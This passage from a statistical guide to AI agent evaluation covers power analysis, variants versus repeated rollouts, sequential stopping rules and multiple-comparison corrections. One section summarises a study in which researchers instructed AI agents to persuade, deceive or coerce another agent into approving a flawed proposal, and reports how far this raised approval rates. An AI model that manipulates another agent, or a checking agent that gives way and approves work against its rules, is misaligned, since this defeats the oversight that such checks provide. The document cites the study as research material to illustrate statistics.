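| Shared variants; claim about new tasks and variants | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Task-specific variants; claim about new tasks and variants | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Claim about these 12 variants and new tasks | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| Claim about these 12 variants and these 50 tasks | 8.1 | 4.0 |

The first three rows differ little here because B's gain varies little between variants. If its standard deviation across variants were 20 points, the first row would start at 19.2 points and the second at 10.5.

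Task-specific variants also strengthen the case for adding tasks rather than variants. With 50 tasks, the minimum detectable effect cannot fall below 5.9 points, however many variants each task has. Adding tasks has no such limit, because each new task also adds new variants. With 200 tasks and 12 task-specific variants each, the developer could detect an effect of 5.2 points using 2,400 rollouts per agent, compared with 6.5 points if all tasks shared the same 12 variants.

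That plan requires 2,400 separate variants, which may be far too many to write and check. Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which groups of participants see different sets of targets. The developer could divide the 50 tasks at random into five groups of ten and give each group its own 12 variants. Each agent would still have 600 rollouts, but these would cover 60 variants instead of 12. If B's gain varies by 20 points across variants, this reduces the minimum detectable effect from 19.2 to 12.6 points. Random division matters because grouping all the banking tasks together, for example, would make differences between the groups another source of noise.

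### When repeated rollouts are worth buying

Repeated rollouts reduce only the noise from the agents' own randomness, so their value depends on how large that noise is. In the base design, with one rollout per combination, the rollout and combination terms have the same divisor, so the minimum detectable effect is 11.1 points however their sum (0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54) is split between them. The split matters once the developer repeats the rollouts. If nearly all of the sum is rollout noise, as assumed above, four rollouts per combination reduce the minimum detectable effect to 8.6 points. If each agent's result on a given combination never varies, the whole sum is in the combination term, and that minimum stays at 11.1 points however many rollouts the developer runs.

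On the phone benchmark DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues report that about 68% of configurations had a success rate of 0% and about 32% had a rate of 100%. This split is weak evidence that agents behave consistently enough to make repeated rollouts uninformative, because many configurations probably had few rollouts. A configuration with only one rollout always scores 0% or 100%, even if the outcome is random. Each task template had only 20 rollouts per model, and these must have been spread over more than one configuration to allow comparisons between configurations that differ only in theme or data.

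A better argument for preferring new configurations, from D'Oro and colleagues, is that users care about average success across realistic conditions. This argument holds even if the agents behave quite randomly, as long as adding configurations takes few resources.

The SWE-bench results of Bjarnason and colleagues fall between the two extremes. The rollout variance estimated earlier for Devstral-2 was about 0.06, so a comparison of two such agents would have a rollout variance of 0.12 instead of 0.50. With the other variance components unchanged, the base design could detect a difference of 8.5 points, and using four rollouts per combination would reduce this only to 7.8 points.

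To find out which case applies, the developer can run agent A a second time on 100 randomly chosen combinations of task and variant and count how often the two results disagree. Half the share that disagree estimates A's rollout variance, so 40 disagreements would give an estimate of 0.20. Doing the same for agent B gives the rest of the rollout component.

When new tasks or variants are easy to create, adding them is usually a better use of the testing budget than repeating rollouts, even if rollouts are noisy. There are three main exceptions. If the claim covers only a known list of tasks and variants, rollout noise is the only noise, and running each combination four times instead of once halves the standard error. If the developer needs to know why a particular combination fails, several attempts can show whether the agent always fails there or failed once by chance. And if new variants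 are hard to create and check, repeating the existing ones may be the most efficient way to gain precision.

### When a new variant costs more than a rollout

Suppose the tasks are fixed and the developer must choose between writing more shared variants and repeating existing ones. Let K be the resources needed to write and check one variant, measured as an equivalent number of rollout pairs (one rollout by each agent). Running a variant R times on each of T tasks takes another TR pairs, so the total for each variant is K + TR.

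Apart from the task term, the variance of B's average gain is (w + u/R)/V, where

w = s²(variant) + s²(task×variant)/T and u = s²(rollout)/T.

With a fixed budget, the number of variants is the budget divided by K + TR. The developer therefore wants the value of R that makes (w + u/R)(K + TR) as small as possible. Multiplying out gives wK + uT, which don't depend on R, plus wTR + uK/R. The sum of the last two is smallest when they are equal, so

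R = √(uK/(wT)).

In the running example, w is 0.0025 + 0.04/50 = 0.0033 and u is 0.50/50 = 0.01. With 50 tasks, the rule becomes R = 0.25 × √K. The table shows the results for two ways of making variants, each with a total budget of 4,800 pairs. If a person writes and checks each variant by hand, making one uses as much of the budget as running 200 pairs (K = 200). If a program generates the variants, making one uses as much as running 10 pairs (K = 10).

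| Cost of a variant | Best R by the rule | Many variants, one rollout each | Fewer variants, four rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs | 3.5 | 19 variants: 9.5 points | 12 variants: 8.6 points |
| 10 pairs | 0.8, so 1 | 80 variants: 7.0 points | 22 variants: 7.5 points |

If variants are expensive to write, running each one four times is better than writing seven more variants. If a program can generate variants cheaply, one rollout of each is enough. The two choices break even when writing a variant costs as much as running about 66 pairs. A mediocre allocation is usually only modestly worse than a good one, so the developer doesn't need precise costs.

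The rule assumes that the pilot's estimates are right. If B's gain varies by 20 points across variants, w is more than ten times larger, and the best R for the expensive variants falls from 3.5 to 1. *Power contours* (2019) uses a similar approach for psychology experiments, searching for the cheapest combination of participants and trials that reaches 80% power, but advises caution in using it. The developer can guard against poor pilot estimates by repeating the calculation with a pessimistic value for each component and choosing a design that performs reasonably in every case.

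### How many runs a coding benchmark needs

Bjarnason and colleagues provide a table of required runs for SWE-bench Verified, where one run is a single attempt at each of the 500 software issues. They calculate the number of runs per agent from

n ≥ 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ/Δ]².

σ is the run-to-run standard deviation of an agent's overall score, and Δ is the true improvement. At 5% significance and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so their sum is 2.8. The factor of 2 appears because both agents' scores contain noise. The three standard deviations in the table, in percentage points, are the lowest, median and highest that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

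| True improvement | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

At the median level of noise and 80% power, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs, or 4,500 rollouts, per agent. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs, because halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs needed. At 95% power, detecting a two-point improvement takes 15 runs.

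These numbers cover only rollout noise. Comparing the agents task by task wouldn't reduce them, because task difficulty is the same in every run and σ already excludes it.

For a claim about software issues in general, the developer has to restore the task term. Suppose one agent's gain over the other has a standard deviation of 15 points across issues, as in the running example. With 500 tasks, the minimum detectable effect can't fall below 2.8 × 15/√500, or 1.9 points. Detecting a one-point improvement would require at least 1,764 tasks, regardless of the number of runs. A two-point improvement is barely above the limit for 500 tasks, so detecting it would take about 75 runs instead of nine. These figures depend on the assumed 15 points, but they illustrate how quickly the requirement grows when the claim extends beyond the tasks tested.

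The table also doesn't cover changes to the environment, because every run starts from the same conditions. Its numbers therefore can't be used to estimate how many variants a robustness test needs.

The formula also uses the normal distribution, which assumes that σ is known in advance. This is a smaller problem and affects the entries with very few runs. If the developer has to estimate σ from the runs themselves, nine runs per agent give about 76% power to detect a two-point improvement, and ten are needed for 80%. Two runs per agent give less than 50% power to detect a five-point improvement. With one run per agent, the developer can't estimate σ and has to take it from earlier tests.

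### Estimating power by simulation

The formula is exact only for a complete grid in which the gain varies in the same way everywhere. Real tests often have missing runs, agents close to 0% or 100%, or an analysis, such as a mixed-effects model, for which no simple formula exists. The developer can then invent data with a known gain, analyse them as planned, and see how often the analysis finds it:

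1. Choose a true gain, the agents' average success rates and the variance components.
2. Draw random tasks, variants and combinations, and compute each agent's success rate for every combination. Working in log-odds keeps the rates between 0% and 100%.
3. Draw a pass or fail for every planned rollout, and delete some if the real test is likely to have missing runs.
4. Run the primary test exactly as the plan describes it.
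5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 2,000 repetitions, a power estimate near 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The developer should also run the simulation with a true gain of zero, where about 5% of the results should be significant. If the share is much higher, the analysis is wrong, perhaps because it treats shared variants as if each task had its own. A high power estimate from that analysis can't be trusted.

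Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend software for power calculations of this kind. They checked how much smaller two large reaction-time studies could have been without losing too much power, and concluded that a reaction-time experiment should have at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 participants and 40 stimuli. This figure doesn't apply directly to agents, because a reaction time contains more information than a pass or fail. In the running example, 40 tasks under 40 variants would detect a gain of 8.7 points.

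*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the power of a whole study can differ greatly from that of its parts. The researchers had one AI agent ask a second to approve a flawed proposal, which the second was supposed to check against written rules. In some runs, they instructed the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. A cell here is one pair of models in one environment. For each pair in each scenario, they ran 100 attempts with the instruction and 100 without it.

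In an environment with a single scenario, each cell therefore compares 100 runs with 100 others. If the second agent normally approves 10% of proposals, the 2.8 rule gives a minimum detectable effect of about 15 percentage points. If it normally approves 50%, the minimum is about 20 points, and it would be 31 with only 40 runs on each side. Smith and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold to correct for multiple tests, so their actual minimum detectable effects are higher.

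Averaging over many cells gives much more power. With 50 cells of this size, the standard error of the average effect is about a seventh of that for one cell, so the minimum detectable effect at a 50% approval rate falls from 20 points to 2.8. Across the three environments with an approval decision, Smith and colleagues found that the instruction to coerce raised the approval rate by a statistically significant 5.7 points on average. An effect that small would usually go undetected in a single cell of 100 runs on each side. The instruction to persuade had a larger average effect of 18.9 points, but the increase was significant in only 29 of its 50 cells. Some of the other 21 may have had real effects too small to detect in one cell.

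The extra power is for a claim about the average across these pairs of models and six scenarios. That average can't establish that coercion works for any particular pair or in a new scenario, and it can hide effects in opposite directions. Smith and colleagues found that persuasion had an average effect close to zero in a separate environment where two agents negotiated a meeting time. The persuading agent gained in some negotiations, but others ended without a deal, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

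The same choice arises when comparing agents A and B. With the cautious variance components used here, a test with 50 tasks under a single variant can detect only gaps of about 30 points or more, while the average over 12 variants can detect a gain of about 11. A developer who wants to know whether B handles the dark theme better has to plan for that question separately, because detecting a ten-point gap under that theme alone would take about 440 tasks.

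## Stopping early when rollouts are expensive

Detecting a five-point gain took 5,040 rollouts per agent in the running example. The developer won't want to pay for all of them if agent B turns out to be far better than A. However, repeating an ordinary test as results arrive and stopping at the first significant result produces far more than 5% false positives. Tests designed for repeated checks avoid this problem, but in a grid of tasks and variants they also depend on the order of the runs.

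### How repeated looks create false findings

Suppose "B" is a relabelled copy of A, so any gap between them is noise. The developer checks for a significant difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the test and stops if there is one. The gap fluctuates as results come in, so five looks give five chances of a false positive. The table shows the chance of at least one false positive with equally spaced looks.

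| Looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The figures for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks come from a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues, summarised in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. The figure for ten comes from a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. Five looks give a lower false-positive rate than the 23% for five independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data, and four-fifths of the results at the fifth look were already included at the fourth. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and a developer who never stopped running rollouts would be certain to see a significant result eventually.

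Adding 50 tasks because the first 50 came close to significance also counts as a second look, even if nobody planned it.

### Boundaries fixed in advance

Medical researchers usually solve this with a group-sequential test, which has a stricter threshold at each look. For agents A and B, it could work like this:

1. Divide the test into five batches. Each batch has ten new tasks with their own 12 variants, or 120 rollouts per agent. The batches are then independent of each other, as the standard thresholds require.
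2. Choose a threshold for each look, so that the five looks together have a 5% chance of a false positive.
3. After each batch, analyse all the results so far. Stop if the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the agents were equally good) is below the threshold.
4. Stop after the fifth batch whatever the result.

Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and ends close to 5%. The table lists both sets of thresholds, taken from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, and the gap each threshold would require under the cautious variance components used earlier.

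| Rollouts per agent | Pocock threshold | Gap needed | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.0158 | 20.1 points | 0.000005 | 38.1 points |
| 240 | 0.0158 | 14.2 points | 0.0013 | 19.0 points |
| 360 | 0.0158 | 11.6 points | 0.0085 | 12.7 points |
| 480 | 0.0158 | 10.1 points | 0.0228 | 9.5 points |
| 600 | 0.0158 | 9.0 points | 0.0417 | 7.6 points |

A single test at the end would need a gap of 7.3 points. Pocock's rule therefore loses noticeable power if the test runs to the end, and the developer has to plan a larger maximum number of rollouts to make up for it. In an example with three looks and 90% power, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a maximum sample size 15% larger than for a single-look test, but an average 28% smaller if the true effect is as large as planned. For O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the maximum is 2% larger and the average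 20% smaller. Neither rule saves rollouts if the agents are equally good, because the test then usually runs to the end. To save rollouts in that case, the developer also needs a rule for stopping when a significant result has become unlikely.

Looks don't always happen on schedule, for instance because a server crashes. An alpha-spending function allows for this by specifying how much of the 5% the developer may have used by each stage of the test. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, the first of three looks comes after 76 observations instead of 66, which raises the threshold for that look from 0.0226 to 0.0253 and slightly lowers the threshold for the second. But the timing of the looks must not depend on the results.

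Stopping early also exaggerates the gain. Under Pocock's rule, the developer can stop after the first batch only if the observed gap is at least 20 points. If the true gain is 10 points, any gain reported at that stage is therefore at least twice the true one. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated trials with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, and found an average estimate of 0.53 among the significant trials.

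### A test that is valid at every moment

Group-sequential tests need a maximum sample size and a plan for when to check the results. An alternative lets the developer check after every rollout and continue for as long as the budget lasts. It works like a series of bets on B. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare robot control programs.

The developer starts with a total of 1. For each new pair of rollouts, one by each agent on the same task and variant, the developer multiplies the total by

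1 + s × (B's result − A's result),

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The stake s lies between 0 and 1, and the developer sets it before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.5, the total grows by half if only B passes, halves if only A passes, and stays the same if the results agree.

If B is no better than A, the total cannot grow on average, however much is bet, so a total that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The developer can declare B better as soon as the total reaches 40, with a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a second series of bets, on A, uses the other 2.5%. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process and its value at any moment an e-value.

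Suppose the developer draws each pair at random, with replacement, from the 600 combinations of task and variant. The table shows one possible sequence. The last column is the p-value from an ordinary sign test, which counts only the pairs where the agents' results differ and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly.

| Pairs so far | Only B passed | Only A passed | Running total | Ordinary p-value |
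|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 12.8 | 0.04 |
| 19 | 8 | 2 | 6.4 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 13 | 2 | 48.7 | 0.007 |

A developer who checked the ordinary p-value after each pair would have stopped at pair 16, but the result would no longer have been significant three pairs later. The running total first passes 40 at pair 30.

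Thirty pairs are enough in this sequence because the agents differ by 37 points. If A instead passes 60% of the time and B 70%, independently, B alone passes in 28% of pairs and A alone in 18%. A stake of 0.5 is then too large. The total tends to shrink even though B is better, because a loss shrinks it by a larger factor than a win grows it. The best stake is (28 − 18)/(28 + 18), or 0.22. Even with this stake, the total takes about 340 pairs on average to reach 40, close to the 350 that a fixed-size test with 80% power would need. The developer doesn't know the best stake in advance but can adjust the stake as results come in, as long as each stake depends only on earlier pairs.

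The same idea gives a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to let a tester stop once a benchmark score is precise enough. The developer could stop when the whole interval lies above zero, or when the whole interval lies below the plan's five-point minimum.

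This freedom reduces power. In simulated school trials with 100 looks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a false-positive rate of 37.6% for ordinary tests and about 2% for three e-processes. Because 2% is well below the permitted 5%, e-process tests take longer than necessary to detect real effects. A group-sequential test is usually better if the developer can fix the maximum sample size and the schedule of looks in advance.

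### Savings in robot trials

Early stopping is especially useful in robotics, where a person often has to reset the scene after every trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test for comparing two policies, the programs that control a robot. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials, and a computer works out beforehand which combinations of successes justify stopping. STEP divides the permitted false-positive rate evenly over the possible stopping points. The table shows when STEP would have stopped in completed trials.

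| Comparison | Trials per policy | Success rates | STEP stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 50 | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 50 | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Placing a carrot, more and fewer distracting objects | 100 | 59% and 68% | No decision |
| Placing a spoon (simulated) | 500 | 8% and 39% | 36 |
| Placing an eggplant (simulated) | 500 | 40% and 56% | 131 |
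| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 500 | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover maximums from 50 to 500 trials, so setting a high maximum did little harm.

The three simulated comparisons needed a total of 392 trials per policy instead of 1,500. Much of this 74% saving comes from comparing against a plan that gives every task 500 trials regardless of difficulty. A fixed-size test with 80% power would have needed only about 35 trials for the spoon task if the experimenters had known the size of the gap in advance. Snyder and colleagues claim a smaller saving, up to 32% over other sequential methods, which needed 554 and 578 trials for the same three tasks.

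Early stopping didn't help in the carrot comparison, which is the closest to a typical robustness test. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator would need to allow up to 500 trials to detect a nine-point drop reliably.

STEP assumes that trials are independent draws from the same conditions, which isn't true of rollouts that share tasks and variants. It is also designed for small tests. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a robot-learning paper that uses STEP, switches to another sequential test above about 600 trials per method because STEP then requires too much computation.

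### How much of a benchmark is enough

Software agents have no scenes to reset, but partial runs are still attractive when tasks are long. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) took completed public results, revealed the tasks in many different orders, and checked when a partial run would have led to the same choice between two agents as the full benchmark.

The main rule in the study reaches a conclusion only if at most 5% of bootstrap resamples point the other way. It also requires every group of tasks, such as those from one code repository, to appear roughly in proportion to its size. Otherwise the comparison stays unresolved. Huang counts a budget as sufficient if it meets these targets:

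- wrong decisions in at most 5% of cases, separately for each direction of error;
- conclusions without the required coverage of task groups in at most 5% of cases;
- at most 25% of comparisons unresolved.

The table shows the smallest share of tasks, in five-point steps, sufficient to tell which agent scores higher ("Any lead") or whether one leads by more than ten points (last column).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Lead above 10 points |
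|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | about 500 | 78 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 300 | 276 | Not reached by 95% | 35% |

Unresolved comparisons explain most of the difference. With a quarter of the tasks, the rule met the targets for errors and coverage on SWE-bench Verified but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Reporting only the error rate would have made the partial run look reliable. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks, because one agent can outscore another by a single task. The result also depends on the coverage rule. When the rule allowed one task fewer per group, 75% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks were enough.

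The AppWorld result doesn't justify running only 15% of a robustness test. The replay covers fixed sets of tasks with no environment variants, and Huang doesn't claim that it predicts results on new tasks. The replay also evaluates each budget separately, so a developer who checked at 15%, 20% and 25% and stopped at the first clear result would still need to correct for repeated looks.

The order of the tasks also mattered. When Huang ran tau-bench's cheapest tasks first and forced a conclusion after a quarter of them, the partial runs cost only 12% as much as full runs. But every run missed the required coverage, and the conclusion was wrong in both cases where one agent truly led by more than ten points.

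### Stopping partway through a grid

A test of many variants is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the obvious way to run it is one variant at a time. Suppose B gains 20 points under the first six variants, which resemble its training, and loses 20 under the other six, so its average gain is zero. After four variants and 200 pairs, the developer would see a gap of about 20 points, or four standard errors allowing for rollout noise, and almost any sequential test would stop. The correction for repeated looks doesn't help, since B is better under the variants tested so far. The betting argument also fails, because it requires that when the average gain is zero, the next pair is not expected to favour B, and under the early variants each pair is expected to favour B.

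Running the pairs in random order solves this. Hait (2026) shows in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that if each pair is drawn at random from the mix of conditions that the claim covers, a single confidence sequence for the pooled results is valid for the average gain over that mix, with no correction for the number of conditions. If the developer also wants a separate guarantee for each of 12 equally weighted variants, the interval for the average becomes at least √12 (about 3.5) times as wide in Hait's simplified model, so matching the original width would take at least 12 times as many pairs.

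A Bayesian analysis needs random order too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule, but still requires that early items not differ systematically from late ones.

With random draws, an early stop may still leave some variants with very few runs. Balanced blocks prevent this by giving every variant the same number of runs whenever the test stops. The developer shuffles the 50 tasks, runs each one under all 12 variants before moving to the next, and checks the results only after completing such a block of 12 pairs. The betting test then uses the block's average gain as one observation, in place of the difference between two results.

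The right unit to complete before each look depends on the claim:

| Claim covers | Unit to complete before a look |
|---|---|
| These 50 tasks and 12 variants | One pair, drawn at random from the grid with replacement |
| New tasks, these 12 variants | One task under all 12 variants |
| New tasks and new variants | A batch of new tasks with its own newly drawn variants |

The developer plans to make the broadest claim, so they need the batches described in the last row. If every batch used the same 12 variants, any luck in choosing them would affect every look, and no stopping rule could correct for it.

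Running rollouts in parallel can undo the random order, because short rollouts finish first and may come from easier tasks. The developer should wait for every rollout in a unit to finish before analysing that unit. Stopping early also leaves less data than planned for secondary questions, such as which variant is hardest, so a developer who needs those answers may have to complete the grid.

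## Testing many variants without false findings

Suppose agents A and B are equally good under all 12 variants, and the developer tests each variant separately at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. If the tests are independent, all 12 are correct with probability 0.95¹², or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one false finding. Tests that share tasks aren't fully independent, which usually brings that chance below 46%. The average number of false findings is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 either way. A correction procedure makes each test stricter to keep the error rate for the whole set at a chosen level.

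### Deciding which tests belong together

Every correction depends on which tests are grouped into a family, and no formula determines the grouping. A workable rule is to put two tests in the same family if a significant result in either would support the same claim. If the developer would claim that B handles some changes better than A after a significant result on any of the 12 variants, all 12 tests belong in one family.

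The family of tests grows quickly. Testing both the success rate and the drop from the clean condition makes 24 tests, and comparing B with three rivals instead of one raises that to 72. Alternative analyses also add to the family, such as running the analysis with and without a suspicious variant, even if the announcement reports only one version. These alternatives are hard to count afterwards, which is another reason to specify a single analysis in the plan.

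Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows how the claim determines the family of tests. On a leaderboard of ten models, claiming that each model beats the one ranked just below it requires nine tests, while letting readers compare any two models requires 45. Kotawala declares both families before looking at any p-values.

The order matters because a developer who has seen the results can usually find a family that gives the result they want. Suppose one theme has a p-value of 0.014. In a family of 12, the simplest correction requires a p-value below 0.0042, so the result fails. If the developer then decides that the three themes were always a separate family, the limit rises to 0.0167 and the same result passes.

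### Three corrections applied to one list

The p-values below are invented, with larger gaps than in the main example so that the procedures give different results. Each comes from a comparison of A and B under one variant. Seven of the 12 are below 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | All three |
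| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 | All three |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.0230 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.0240 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 | None |
| 8 | 0.0900 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 | None |
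| 9 | 0.1800 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | None |
| 10 | 0.3400 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 | None |
| 11 | 0.5700 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 | None |
| 12 | 0.8300 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 12 tests a p-value must be at or below 0.05/12 to count as a finding. The chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances, which is at most 12 × 0.05/12 = 5%. This holds however the tests are related.

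**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12. If that one passes, Holm compares the next with 0.05/11, then 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first failure, here at rank 4. To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose that five of the 12 variants truly make no difference. When Holm reaches the first of these five, at least five tests remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/5. The chance that any of the five has a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never detects fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values.

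**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, which is a more lenient criterion. It compares the p-value at rank k with k × 0.05/12, finds the last rank that passes, and declares every result up to that rank a finding. The p-value at rank 5 is above its limit, but it still counts because rank 6 passes. If no variant mattered, a limit of 0.025 would let through about 12 × 0.025 = 0.3 false findings on average, which is 5% of the six findings declared. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

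A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many repetitions, so more than 5% of these six findings could be false. Whether a doubtful result passes also depends on the other variants in the family. Adding a few on which B obviously wins moves the doubtful results to higher ranks, where the limits are looser. The procedure suits a developer who wants a shortlist of variants to investigate and can tolerate some false leads. Holm is safer for a public statement that B is better with larger text.

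### Using the correlation between variants

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests. If B's gains under different variants tend to be lucky or unlucky together, 12 tests give chance fewer than 12 separate opportunities, and a looser limit is enough. Maximum-statistic methods estimate that limit from the data. The permutation method of Westfall and Young works like this for agents A and B:

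1. For each variant, divide B's average gain over the 50 tasks by its standard error.
2. For each task, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two agents' results on that task under all 12 variants at once.
3. Recompute the 12 ratios and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The value that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed is the limit.
5. Declare a difference for each variant whose original ratio exceeds the limit. Then remove those variants, compute a new limit for the rest, and continue until nothing new passes.

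If the agents are equally good, swapping their labels makes no difference on average, so the swapped results show what chance alone produces. Swapping the labels for a whole task at once preserves any correlation between the variants. Romano and Wolf's method uses the same stepwise removal but can work with a bootstrap, in which the developer draws tasks with replacement and subtracts the observed gains so that the resampled data contain no true gain.

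The benefit depends on how strong the correlation is. For 12 tests with normally distributed results and the same correlation between every pair, the table shows the limit and the number of tasks the developer needs, as a multiple of the number needed for one uncorrected test.

| Method and correlation | Limit in standard errors | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, any correlation | 2.87 | 1.75 times |
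| Maximum statistic, 0 | 2.86 | 1.74 times |
| Maximum statistic, 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.66 times |
| Maximum statistic, 0.9 | 2.41 | 1.35 times |

Results for different variants can be weakly correlated even when the variants share tasks. Under the cautious variance components used earlier, B's gain on a task under one variant has a variance of 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.5625, and only the task component, 0.0225, is shared across variants. The correlation is therefore 0.04, so the maximum-statistic method gives almost the same result as Bonferroni. If the agents always gave the same result in the same conditions, the rollout component of 0.50 would be zero and the correlation would rise to 0.36. The method helps most when rollout noise is small and some tasks favour B under every variant.

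Comparing each of the 12 variants with a clean condition shows which ones harm agent B. These comparisons have another source of correlation because all 12 drops are measured against the same clean runs. If the groups are independent and equal in size, any two drops have a correlation of 0.5. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing many treatments with one control, uses this correlation to set the limit, which is 2.77 standard errors for 12 variants in a large test.

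Extra clean runs are again worthwhile. Running the 50 clean tasks four times instead of once raises B's total from 650 rollouts to 800 but cuts the rollout variance of every drop by 37.5%. Dunnett's standard formula assumes independent groups, but all 13 conditions here share the same tasks, so a maximum-statistic method that resamples whole tasks, including their clean runs, fits better.

### What correction costs

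A stricter limit means that a real difference has to be larger, or the test has to be larger, for the same 80% power. Under Bonferroni with m tests, the required number of tasks is multiplied by

[(z(m) + 0.84) / (1.96 + 0.84)]²,

where z(m) is the limit in standard errors. The last column below applies this to a single variant in the running example, with 50 tasks and one rollout each.

| Tests in the family | Limit for each p-value | Tasks needed | Detectable gap under one variant |
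|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 times | 30 points |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 1.33 times | 34 points |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 1.75 times | 39 points |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 2.11 times | 43 points |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.38 times | 46 points |

Correcting for more variants raises the required gap slowly, because each additional standard error makes a chance result much rarer. Having only 50 tasks is the main difficulty in studying single variants, since even an uncorrected test needs a gap of 30 points. Detecting a ten-point gap under one variant takes about 440 tasks without correction and 770 with it.

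The figure for 40 tests matches a calculation by Kotawala, who compared five language models in pairs on four benchmarks. A comparison counted as unresolved if the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Bonferroni raised the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14 out of 40. The three that changed had gaps of more than two and at most 15 points. All seven smaller gaps were already unresolved without correction, and all six larger ones remained resolved with it. Holm's requirement is never higher than Bonferroni's, so 2.11 is an upper limit for Holm too.

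### Eleven procedures compared by simulation

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared ten multiple-comparison corrections and uncorrected testing as part of building evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations tested 3 to 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, on the same 15 to 1,000 items and compared every pair of conditions. The table gives selected results for pass-or-fail data, averaged over these settings. Power here is the chance that the best condition differs significantly from every other.

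| Procedure | Chance of a false finding | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The false-finding column makes Benjamini–Hochberg look better than it is. Bonferroni and Shaffer have identical error rates at every sample size, as happens when no condition truly differs from any other. In that situation any finding is false, so controlling the false discovery rate also controls the family-wise rate. When some differences are real, Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false findings. Arawjo includes it only for reference.

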